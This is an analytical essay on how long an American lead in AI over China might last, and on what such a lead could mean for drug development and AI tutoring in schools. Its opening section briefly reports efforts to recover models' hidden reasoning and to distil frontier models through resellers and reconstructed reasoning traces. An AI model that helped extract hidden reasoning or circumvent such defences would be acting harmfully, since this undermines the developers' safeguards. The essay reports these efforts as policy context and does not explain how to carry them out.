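American companies have made distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide the step-by-step reasoning their models produce before answering, which is the most useful material for training another model. ChinaTalk reports that OpenAI's testers used to recover the hidden reasoning in 54 percent of attempts and now succeed in under 1 percent. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent.

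It is uncertain whether these defences will hold. Resellers in China sell access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and training on this reconstructed reasoning greatly improved other models. Coding is especially hard to protect because an agent edits files and runs tests on the customer's own computer, so the customer can record every action. The customer can also check whether the code works and train a model on the successful attempts without seeing the agent's reasoning.

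Published ideas shorten a lead even when nobody breaks a rule. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how innovations reach laboratories with little computing power when researchers change jobs, talk to one another, or reconstruct a method from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several companies released their own. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough to make others invest in it.

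Open-weight releases speed this up, because anyone can study and adapt the model itself. They currently benefit other countries and smaller American companies more than they help China catch up, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. K3 will have shortened the American lead over everyone who can run it.

Chinese companies also get American chips. According to McGuire, the White House says Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and with data it took from American laboratories. If Jake Sullivan is right that smuggling and remote access multiply China's effective chip supply about tenfold, the controls have serious gaps.

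### What the chip rules cover

The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed some of these restrictions. It began to review licence applications for chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. It capped shipments to China at half the volume the maker sells to American customers. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits under that rule.

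Ahmed lists tighter rules on renting chips and the defences against distillation among the pressures that could push Chinese models further behind. IFP wants Congress and the Commerce Department to close the remaining gaps, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and track where American chips go. It also wants the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department to help companies counter distillation. It aims to give the United States more time and leverage to manage the risks of automating AI research.

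### What lengthens a lead

The strongest reason to expect the American lead to last is the country's advantage in compute, which IFP estimates is 16-fold. Cottier and Bye's comparison of the Huawei and SpaceX data centres also supports this. They found that energy is not China's problem, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more power for the same work.

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that China cannot overcome its shortage of AI chips by 2027. Huawei can make chips almost as good as Nvidia's H100, an older model than the H200, but it has relied on advanced silicon wafers from the Taiwanese company TSMC, and export controls limit it to the wafers it can smuggle. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC is trying to replace them. The argument holds even on assumptions that favour China, such as weak American enforcement and a rapid pooling of Chinese computing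 power. But it covers only the next year or so, and a country that wants decades to revive its industries needs a lead that lasts even after China learns to build its own advanced chips.

American companies' higher earnings add to their advantage. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, partly because they give their best models away. Their low earnings limit how many chips they could buy even if the rules allowed them to buy more.

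AI's help with AI research could also lengthen the lead. New evidence came in November 2026, when OpenAI published its history of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, although the usual relationship between compute and loss would suggest a slowdown.

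This does not mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. Pretraining is only one stage of making a model, OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, and METR estimates in other work that Anthropic's overall progress is about twice its historical speed. The ECI showed no acceleration up to August. Its trend line implied a frontier of about 164.5 points by the middle of that month, but the best released model was still Fable 5 at 162.5. Models held back from release might account for the difference.

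If the speed-up is real and Chinese laboratories don't get it, the lead will grow in points even if it stays at seven months, as in the doubled case in the table. But Chinese researchers can use American coding models, through resellers if necessary, and can build on their own models once these are good enough. AI-assisted research would therefore widen the lead only to the extent that the best assistants stay inside American companies, or that running them takes more chips than China has.

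### Abiri's case against the durable lead

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that policymakers are wrong to count on a lasting lead in AI, because capabilities spread quickly. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. This is one of his objections to what he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that a country should dismantle safety rules to win the AI race. If an advantage disappears in months, he argues, it makes no sense to give up safety permanently to get it.

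His figures match the gap in Arena ratings that Stanford published, which fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. These figures have the weakness of all such percentages, and Stanford's 2026 figure is slightly higher, at 2.7 percent. The gap in months shrank after GPT-4 but has never closed on Epoch's index.

Abiri is right about any single capability. Chinese models have matched new American ones after about seven months on average. But by then the United States has had something better, and it has been ahead continuously since at least 2023. A lead like this might help a country that benefits from always having the newer model, but it won't help one that needs exclusive use of a particular model for years.

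A 16-fold advantage in compute has produced a lead of only about half a year, which weakens the argument that compute will make a lead last. Supporters of a long lead argue that AI differs from technologies that spread as soon as people understand them, because training and running a frontier model takes chips, which the United States can restrict. In July the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Days later the Chinese company Moonshot, with roughly 300 employees, announced K3, as The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs to question their compute advantage* recounts.

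Returns to compute diminish quickly in IFP's figures, with each doubling adding only a little over three months to the lead. A lead of 24 months, the top of Anthropic's range, would require about 170 times China's compute if nothing else changed. If China narrowed the compute ratio from 16 to four, the compute-based lead would fall to about six and a half months, even if all distillation stopped.

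Abiri's policy conclusion may hold even if he is wrong about how long a lead lasts. If compute keeps the United States ahead, modest safety rules will not end its lead, which is close to what ChinaTalk argues about slowing down. If the lead will disappear whatever Washington does, abandoning the rules will achieve very little. Deregulation makes the most sense if the lead could last but a few months of regulatory delay would end it.

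### What would settle the dispute

The next year should be a good test of how much distillation matters. If distillation is worth six and a half months and American companies really have cut it by 90 percent or more, Chinese models should fall towards a year behind as Chinese laboratories run out of fresh American data. If the gap stays at six or seven months, that would suggest those laboratories are better innovators than IFP assumes. Tighter rules on rented chips are arriving at the same time and could also widen the gap, which will make the result harder to interpret.

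scaling01's forecast is easier to check. It has a Chinese model reaching 161 points on the ECI, roughly the level of Mythos Preview, around 7 March 2027, with a 90 percent range from late December 2026 to mid-June. A date near the beginning of that range would support Abiri, and a date after June would support those who think compute protects the lead.

Better data on unreleased models would remove the largest known distortion in estimates of the American lead. American companies could tell CAISI when each model first reached its tested level inside the company, and CAISI could use those dates to calculate and publish the gap without revealing anything else about the models. More private tests of Chinese models would also help, since DeepSeek V4 looked two months behind on the tests its developer chose and eight months behind on the US government's.

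Testing whether AI-assisted research is widening the lead requires tracking the gap in both months and points. If this research speeds itself up, as Anthropic expects, both measures should grow from quarter to quarter. If the gap in points grows while the gap in months stays at about seven, progress is speeding up in both countries, and China is following the same path about seven months behind.

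## What a lead could do for medicines

A new drug usually takes more than ten years to develop, far longer than the few months by which American models lead Chinese ones. The lead could still matter if AI greatly shortened development, or if being first at an early step brought lasting rewards.

### From target to approval

Developing a drug usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) that helps cause a disease. Chemists look for a compound that acts on the target and adjust it until it is potent, stable and apparently safe. The company tests the best version, called the candidate, on animals for about a year before giving it to people. Phase 1 trials test which doses are safe in a few dozen volunteers. Phase 2 trials test for signs of benefit in up to a few hundred patients. Phase 3 trials measure the benefit against a placebo or an existing drug in hundreds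 or thousands of patients. A regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, then decides whether doctors may prescribe the drug.

The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group, calculated the usual times and success rates from trials that ran between 2011 and 2020. The figure for the first stage comes from *AI Meets IPF*, an article by Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI.

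| Stage | Typical time | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a candidate | 2.5 to 4 years | not counted |
| Animal tests | about 1 year | not counted |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91% |

Only about 8 percent of the drugs that enter Phase 1 reach patients, and those take ten and a half years to get there. Another Insilico article, *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug*, gives a cost of more than $2 billion per drug. Estimates that high usually include spending on drugs that fail.

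AI has shortened the first stage. Insilico says it now needs 13 months on average to get from the start of a project to a drug candidate, which saves 17 to 35 months, or between a tenth and a fifth of the whole process. In the later stages, AI can find suitable patients and draft the paperwork, but a trial that measures how much patients' lungs decline over a year still takes at least a year.

AI could help more by raising the success rate in Phase 2, where drugs fail most often, commonly because the drug's target matters less in patients than in laboratory animals. If AI doubled the rate to 58 percent, companies would get twice as many approved drugs from the same number of candidates, though none would arrive sooner. There is little sign yet that AI is raising the rate. According to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, Insilico's own researchers wrote in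 2025 that AI-discovered drugs had generally failed Phase 2 about as often as other drugs. But that comparison covers few drugs, and companies designed them with much weaker AI than they have now.

### Amodei's compressed century

The boldest forecast, in Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, is that AI would let biologists make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten, enough to eliminate most cancers and to prevent or treat nearly all infectious and inherited diseases.

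The forecast assumes what Amodei calls powerful AI, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Many copies would work at once, directing experiments as well as analysing results. He reasons that a few broadly useful inventions, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, account for more than half of the progress in biology, and that a much larger supply of talented researchers would produce them at least ten times as fast as now. Bounded and jagged AI might meet his definition in mathematics but fall short of it in biology, so only part of the forecast applies to World Six.

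Amodei thinks intelligence is one of several limits on progress. He compares it to a factor of production, like land or labour, so adding more of it helps less when something else is scarce. In biology, the other limits he names are the shortage of good data, the speed of the physical world, the complexity of living things and, later on, clinical trials.

In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty thinks Amodei passes over these limits too quickly. Human cells divide about once a day, and copying a piece of DNA into cells, a step in nearly all molecular biology, takes up to a week. Biologists also can't predict some simple results, such as whether a bacterium given a plant gene will make a working protein, without trying the experiment. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket had ruined one of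 its projects. To catch the problem, a robot would have had to notice the oily film on the dish.

These objections challenge the forecast's speed more than its direction, and McCarty suggests ways around some of them, such as replacing the usual laboratory bacterium with one that divides twice as fast. McCarty's essay leaves out clinical trials, which take up most of the time needed to develop a drug.

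Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. Detecting a small benefit takes many patients, whereas a drug that works very well can get through trials quickly, as the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 did in about nine months. Statistics partly support him, since a drug with twice the benefit needs only about a quarter as many patients to prove it.

But 50 years of progress would normally include several generations of treatments, with researchers designing each one from what they learned by giving the last one to patients. If a generation takes ten years, fitting five into a decade means cutting each to two years. Amodei's schedule is therefore easier to believe for laboratory discoveries than for medicines in pharmacies, unless trials change a great deal.

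### What the trials have found

AI has contributed more to rentosertib than to any other drug. Rentosertib is Insilico's treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company used AI first to pick the target, an enzyme called TNIK that nobody had linked to fibrosis, and then to generate the molecule that blocks it. Insilico went from looking for a target to naming a drug candidate in about 18 months.

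*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the Phase 2a trial, which randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses of the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Neither patients nor doctors knew who got which. The trial mainly tested safety, and the share of patients with at least one adverse event was similar across the groups, at 72 to 83 percent on the drug and 71 percent on placebo.

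The more exciting result came from a secondary outcome. Patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air at the end than at the start (95 percent confidence interval 11 to 186), while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less (interval from 116 less to 76 more). A rough calculation from these intervals suggests that the true difference between the groups could be anything from slightly below zero to about 250 millilitres. The highest-dose group also had the highest number of serious adverse events, seven among its 18 patients by AJMC's count, compared with three among the 17 on placebo. Rentosertib may well work, but this trial is too small to establish that.

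Insilico Medicine (2026) dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial in September. It plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and follow them for 52 weeks. Zuojun Xu, who leads the trial, expects approval to take three to four years from the start of Phase 3 "under favorable conditions", which means 2029 or 2030. Insilico announced the candidate in February 2021 after 18 months of work, so the whole process would take ten or eleven years. The company saved time at the beginning, but the drug is still on roughly the usual schedule.

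Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is much closer to patients, but AI had a smaller part in it. BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes it as "designed with AI" without going into detail. The American company Nimbus developed it with Schrödinger, whose software mainly calculates from physics how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein, and uses machine learning to search more molecules. The software contributed a better molecule, but researchers already understood its target, the enzyme TYK2. Sotyktu, a pill that the FDA approved in 2022, blocks the same enzyme.

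Zasocitinib's trial results are strong. Takeda, the Japanese company that now owns the drug, ran two Phase 3 trials with 1,801 patients in 21 countries. After 16 weeks, 71 percent of the patients on zasocitinib in one trial had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 32 percent on the older pill apremilast and 11 percent on placebo. The other trial's results were nearly the same. In June 2026, Takeda reported that zasocitinib had also beaten Sotyktu, clearing the skin completely in over 35 percent of patients, more than 2.5 times Sotyktu's rate. No regulator has approved zasocitinib yet, but the FDA is reviewing it on its faster track and expects to decide in the first quarter of 2027.

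Zasocitinib is a good test of Amodei's argument about trials because it works so well. A dozen patients in each group would probably have been enough to show a difference as large as 71 versus 11 percent. Takeda's submission covers nearly 3,000 patients, partly because companies also have to look for rare harms. If a side effect strikes one patient in a thousand, a company must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Regulators have reason to look carefully because TYK2 belongs to the JAK family of enzymes, and existing drugs that block other JAKs carry warnings about heart attacks and cancer. Takeda bought the drug in 2022, after it had passed Phase 2, and is still waiting for a decision four years later.

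### More ideas than laboratories can test

If AI speeds up only the early work, untested ideas should pile up, and many scientists report that they do. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44 percent also said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as running experiments.

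The survey covers all of science, not just medicine. Most of the researchers who ran it work for Google, and they recruited scientists through online panels that may include too many keen users of AI. A longer backlog could also mean that scientists are collecting worse ideas. But other evidence points the same way. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT, found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Academics can read and write faster without running more experiments.

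Checking AI's work takes time too. Of the scientists who told Codreanu and colleagues that AI saves them time, 89 percent said they spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its results, and 46 percent said they spend more than a quarter. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but biologists have to make a protein and test it in living cells. This helps explain why AI has solved famous problems in mathematics in 2026 while medicine has moved much more slowly.

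AI could ease the problem by ranking ideas as well as producing them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver. Peltz chose two, and the company's AI agent Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's choices helped, while two of the agent's blocked scarring. Five drugs are too few to show that the agent is reliably better than an expert, and results in cells may not hold in patients. Still, doctors already know a good deal about the safety of existing drugs, so finding new uses for them is one of the quickest ways to turn an AI's suggestion into a treatment.

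Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* discusses Co-Scientist and Robin, a similar system from the non-profit FutureHouse that identified a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness. Both did in hours the reading and analysis that would take a team weeks or months. But saving a few months doesn't change much when developing a drug takes more than ten years.

### Ways to test faster

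Google DeepMind wants governments to pay for more laboratory capacity and to rent time in public facilities to researchers who need to check AI's predictions. The US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a network of facilities for automated experiments, and the Genesis Mission, a federal AI-for-science programme, will connect national laboratories with universities and AI companies. But James Zou, who builds AI research systems at Stanford, told Hall that current automated laboratories mostly handle some kinds of chemistry, and that experiments on animals are much harder to automate.

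More laboratories would produce more good drug candidates, which then have to go through trials. Britain's RECOVERY trial showed in 2020 how quickly a simple trial can run. Doctors enrolled COVID-19 patients in ordinary hospitals, collected little data on each and compared several treatments at once. Within about 100 days they found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths. The method suits diseases that kill or resolve within weeks and put many people in hospital. It would help less with pulmonary fibrosis, where doctors need about a year to see whether a drug has slowed the decline.

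Money can shorten the process by letting companies overlap steps they normally take in order. In Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme of 2020, the government paid for factories and ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so manufacturing didn't have to wait for trial results. In *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan (2026) wants a similar mobilisation for batteries, drones and factory AI, along with price floors and long-term purchase contracts. He does not apply the idea to medicines.

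A purchase commitment is an advance promise to buy an effective drug at a set price. In 2009, donors pledged $1.5 billion in this way for vaccines against pneumococcal disease in poor countries. Such promises make most sense for diseases whose patients can't pay much, and they cost the government little if every candidate fails. AI strengthens the case for them because it would make drugs cheaper to design, leaving trials as an even larger share of the cost. However, the government would be paying for drugs that nobody would otherwise test, rather than speeding up ones that companies already want.

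### What the national lead adds

None of these measures requires the world's best AI model. Insilico found its target and designed rentosertib between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and any serious laboratory in China or Europe now has better tools than Insilico had then. Codreanu and colleagues also find that scientists use general models mainly for analysis, coding and writing, and rely on specialised models to predict things like protein structures. The American lead is in general models, and developers have published many of the specialised ones.

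A Chinese laboratory can also make do with a slightly older general model, and many Chinese models are free. In testimony to a House committee, Chan (2026) listed healthcare and drug discovery among the aims of China's AI+ plan. Google DeepMind argues that a country's ability to use AI agents across its laboratories may matter more than its ability to train a frontier model. The company sells such agents, but the evidence on drugs supports its argument.

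China may be ahead in testing. The research firm GlobalData counted more than 7,100 clinical trials in China in 2024 and about 6,000 in the United States. Bloomberg counted about 1,250 new drugs entering development in China that year, against about 1,440 in the United States. These counts don't measure the quality of the drugs, but they show that China has the hospitals, patients and companies to test drug candidates found with AI. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up to advise it, warned in April 2025 that China was moving quickly towards dominance in biotechnology after making it a priority for 20 years. The commission thought the United States had about three years to respond and asked for at least $15 billion in federal spending over five years.

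Sullivan thinks China is trying to repeat in biotechnology what it did with batteries, where it captured the supply chain first and then moved ahead in innovation. American biotech companies have been moving contract research, including trials, to China, and he wants an industrial strategy to bring it back. If he is right, American companies could use American AI to design drugs and still depend on Chinese firms to test them.

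A Chinese company that wants to sell a drug in the United States may have to repeat much of its testing, and so lose some of the time it saved by developing the drug in China. In 2022 the FDA declined to approve sintilimab, a lung cancer drug from Eli Lilly and the Chinese company Innovent, because nearly all the evidence came from patients in China. Rentosertib may face the same objection, since its Phase 3 trial is entirely Chinese, and *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes an American Phase 2a trial with 60 patients as still to come. By comparison, AJMC (2025) reports that Boehringer Ingelheim tested nerandomilast, a drug for the same disease, on 1,177 patients in 36 countries.

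### How long the conversion takes

If a laboratory starts work on a new drug in December 2026, it might name a candidate in 13 to 18 months with AI. After a year of animal tests and ten and a half years of trials and review, the drug would reach patients around 2039. On rentosertib's schedule, it would arrive in about 2037. A candidate that has already passed Phase 2 would take about four years, as zasocitinib has.

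On a 13-year schedule, a rival that works 5 percent faster cancels a seven-month lead. The advantage is often even smaller, because for many targets the rival can begin without waiting for an equally good model.

In medicine, a seven-month lead could matter most for a vaccine against a new virus, since one can be developed in less than a year. But Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and spent the next 11 months testing and manufacturing it. Better AI would have saved little of that time. It would help more against a virus like HIV, where scientists still don't know what an effective vaccine should look like.

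The strongest argument that a national lead would matter for medicines is that companies apply for patents at the design stage. A company with the better model could find a new molecule, patent it within a year or two, and keep rivals from making it for about 20 years, so a lead of months could become a monopoly of more than a decade. For this to happen often, the leading model would have to find molecules that slightly older ones couldn't. Rivals can also design a different molecule for the same target, as Nimbus did after Bristol Myers Squibb developed Sotyktu.

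Patents also change hands. The American company Nimbus sold zasocitinib to Takeda for $4 billion upfront, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda’s zasocitinib proves ‘top-notch’ for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update*. The American investors were well paid, but most of the later profit will go to Takeda, which is Japanese. Insilico is hard to assign to any one country. It has a base in Massachusetts, a listing in Hong Kong, a trial in China, and deals with Eli Lilly, the French company Servier and China's Qilu. It earned about $106 million in the first half of 2026, mostly by licensing drugs and doing research for other companies, before any regulator had approved one of its drugs.

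### Patients and the state

Takeda forecasts peak revenue of $3 billion to $6 billion from zasocitinib. If an American company owned the drug and earned $6 billion from it every year, that would equal about 0.02 percent of the American economy. Reaching 2 percent would take around 100 such drugs at once. A country that wants a strategic advantage from medicine would probably get more from controlling supplies that other countries can't replace. Sullivan counts drug ingredients among the inputs that China already controls, and China gained that control without a lead in AI.

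The value to patients is much larger and depends less on who comes first. About 66 million people have psoriasis and about 5 million have idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, and a drug works equally well whichever country's AI designed it. Patients benefit when the best AI improves and more researchers can use it, while the leading state's advantage depends on how far behind its rival is. Widening the lead by keeping foreign scientists away from the best models could therefore leave patients worse off, including those in the leading country who would have taken the drugs those scientists developed.

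Patients also have the most to gain from faster testing. Median survival with pulmonary fibrosis is three to four years, about as long as Xu expects rentosertib to take from the start of Phase 3 to approval. Even if the drug works, many people who have the disease now will die before they can get it, and a better AI model next year would not change that.

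## What a lead could do for education

An AI tutor needs no regulator's approval, so a school can start using one within months, while a new drug takes years to reach patients. But students take years to finish school and find work, so the economic return on better teaching is slow too. In some trials, students who used AI also learned less than those who didn't.

### What AI tutors promise and what teachers fear

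In 1984 the American psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that students with their own tutor did far better than students in ordinary classes, and asked how schools could get the same result affordably. Later studies found smaller gains, though still large for education. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, put the average gain at about 0.3 standard deviations and the cost of intensive tutoring at several thousand dollars per student per year.

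A standard deviation measures how widely students' scores spread around the average. An effect of 0.3 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 62nd percentile, ahead of 62 in every 100 students. An effect of 0.1 would move the same student to the 54th.

Older teaching software could mark an answer wrong and show a prewritten hint. A language model can explain the step where a particular student went wrong, set another problem and check the result, and each extra conversation costs very little.

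The fear is that students will ask chatbots for answers, finishing their homework sooner but getting no practice. FutureEd quotes a researcher, Rismanchian, who worries that this "cognitive surrender" may be happening in writing and science as well as mathematics.

### What the trials found

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey. One group practised with GPT-4 through an ordinary chat window, another used a tutor version instructed to give hints and hold back the answers, and a third had no AI. During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor version scored 127 percent higher. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than the group that had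 practised without AI. The tutor version largely avoided this harm, but its students' gains in practice did not lead to comparable gains on the exam.

The World Bank's trial in Nigeria was more encouraging. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes an after-school English programme for students of about 15 at nine public schools in Benin City. Pairs of students shared a computer for up to twelve 90-minute sessions and worked with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot, which then ran on GPT-4. Teachers supplied the opening prompts and kept the students on task. On a pencil-and-paper test six weeks later, students randomly picked for the programme scored 0.31 standard deviations higher overall than those not picked, and 0.24 higher in English. They also scored 0.21 higher on the school's own English exam, which covered the whole year's material.

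De Simone and colleagues equate these gains with one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling in Nigeria. That implies a normal year adds only about 0.16 standard deviations, so the comparison reflects slow progress in Nigerian schools as much as the effect of AI. The control group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may come from up to 18 additional hours of supervised English rather than from AI. About 36 percent of students in the programme and 50 percent of the control group missed the final test. The effect stayed positive when the researchers allowed for this, but the missing scores make its size less certain.

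They also project that a full school year of the programme would add 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations, assuming that each extra day would help as much as the days they observed. In the longest trial of an AI tutor in ordinary schools, Oreopoulos and Low followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years and found much smaller gains. Within each school, they randomly chose one or two grades whose struggling students would use the Khan Academy website and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in their daily remedial mathematics sessions. This raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. In the second year, the implied effect on students who took part all year was 0.14 standard deviations.

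Most of the control students used other mathematics software, so the trial compared one kind of practice with another. Even so, the gains were about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without any AI. Oreopoulos and Low suspect the gains were no larger because students barely used the tutor. Nearly all tried it, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in 17 percent of exercise sessions that included a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Many of the rest were bare answers, clicks on suggested prompts or messages like "idk".

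Younger children may use AI tutors even less. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) describes a study of a reading tutor in two high-poverty American school districts, where students used it too little for the researchers to find out whether it worked. According to LA School Report, children averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, instead of the planned two 30-minute sessions.

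The two largest recent trials at universities found opposite effects. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, studied 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland. Students in sections with an AI tutor got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students in other sections of the same course, enough to move a median student to about the 36th percentile. Their activity on the course website fell by 0.90 standard deviations, so the tutor may have drawn them away from readings and exercises that worked better. Across all courses, the drop in grades was smaller, at 0.29 standard deviations, and statistically weaker. Grades can also include credit for participation, so part of the drop may not reflect weaker understanding.

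*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found, by contrast, that students whose instructors had designed the AI tools scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on exams taken without AI. The confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.59, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. This trial and the Turkish experiment suggest that adding AI to a course can help or hurt depending on who designs the tool and what it is for.

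AI has also done well when a person stays in the conversation. Black Enterprise's *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer ‘Reliable’ Instruction, Study Finds* (2026) reports on a trial with 165 British pupils in which a Google model drafted replies and human tutors checked them before sending. Pupils who received these replies solved 66.2 percent of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7 percent for pupils whose tutors wrote their own. The trial was small, but it fits the finding of a Stanford research brief, summarised in Langreo's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (2026), that the best results so far come from AI tools made for human tutors. Schools that use AI this way still have to pay the tutors, so they lose much of the saving.

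### Whether the gains last

Some gains last when students take an exam without AI. Students took the tests in Nigeria and at the 19 universities without it, as they did in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026). In that British trial, students revising for GCSE science with an AI tutor scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than students revising in their usual way. But 31 percent of the students dropped out before the final test, and more of them came from the control group.

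There is much less evidence about what students remember months later. De Simone and colleagues did not follow their students beyond the end of the school year. Oreopoulos and Low looked for an effect the following autumn and found none, but the first-year gain was so small that they could not have detected what was left of it. When De Simone and colleagues estimate that their six-week programme will raise students' earnings by 14 percent throughout a 40-year working life, they are therefore assuming that the learning lasts.

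### National programmes

In September 2025, Estonia began its AI Leap programme, which offered AI tools to about 20,000 students in the tenth and eleventh grades and training to about 3,000 teachers. Estonia has no frontier laboratory, so it relies on American companies such as OpenAI for the tools.

Since September 2025, schools in Beijing have had to give pupils at least eight hours of AI lessons a year, and China's education ministry wants nearly all primary and secondary schools to teach AI by 2030. The ministry is more cautious about chatbots, and its 2025 guidelines bar primary pupils from independently using tools that generate open-ended content.

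President Trump signed an executive order in April 2025 that created a White House task force on AI education and a national AI competition for students. It also directed federal departments to favour AI in teacher-training grants and to expand AI apprenticeships. The order could not require AI lessons, because states and school districts control what schools teach.

None of these governments set aside a random group of schools for comparison, so it will be hard to tell how much the programs help students learn. Their goals are mostly about access, teaching hours and training, and a country can meet them all without raising test scores. In Tennessee, 96 percent of students in the classes that researchers could examine closely had tried the tutor.

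### Whether a better model teaches better

Students in Estonia can already use American models, so a national lead would matter for schools only if the newest models taught better and other countries could not get them. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better models teach better. In the study, 2,383 adults, mostly students, took a practice section of the GRE, the American entrance exam for graduate schools. They then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with an expert human tutor or watching unrelated videos, and took a second test without help. The table gives the average gain in percentage points for some of the tutors, adjusted for starting scores.

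| Tutor | Kind | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, extra-high reasoning | private, American | 16.0 | 13.7 to 18.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | private, American | 15.7 | 13.4 to 17.9 |
| Human expert | | 14.9 | 12.4 to 17.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | open-weight, American | 13.1 | 10.7 to 15.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | private, American | 12.6 | 9.8 to 15.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | open-weight, Chinese | 12.2 | 9.8 to 14.5 |
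| No tutor | | 7.8 | 5.8 to 9.7 |

Northcutt and colleagues found no statistically detectable difference among the 12 AI tutors they compared. More advanced models also didn't consistently rank higher. Opus 5 ranked below the older Opus 4.8 and slightly below Gemma, a small model. A session with Gemma cost about 7 cents, compared with $21.24 for GPT-5.5 Pro.

The study was too small to rule out a difference of two or three points between tutors, which would be worth having if it lasted. It measured only what people had learned by the end of the session, and it had no group that practised alone for an hour. Handshake AI, which ran and paid for the study, had an interest in a striking result. But *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a review that pools earlier experiments, also found no significant difference between GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5.

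This makes sense for school subjects. The GRE's mathematics goes no further than a second course in high-school algebra, and every recent model handles that material well. A frontier model might be a better tutor for someone learning to do research in physics, but few people need one for that.

A model's speed may matter more than its intelligence. In the mathematics sessions, students who got faster replies wrote more messages, and those who wrote more solved more practice problems and improved more. GPT-5.5 Pro took a median of 31 seconds to reply, while GPT-5.4 mini took about two.

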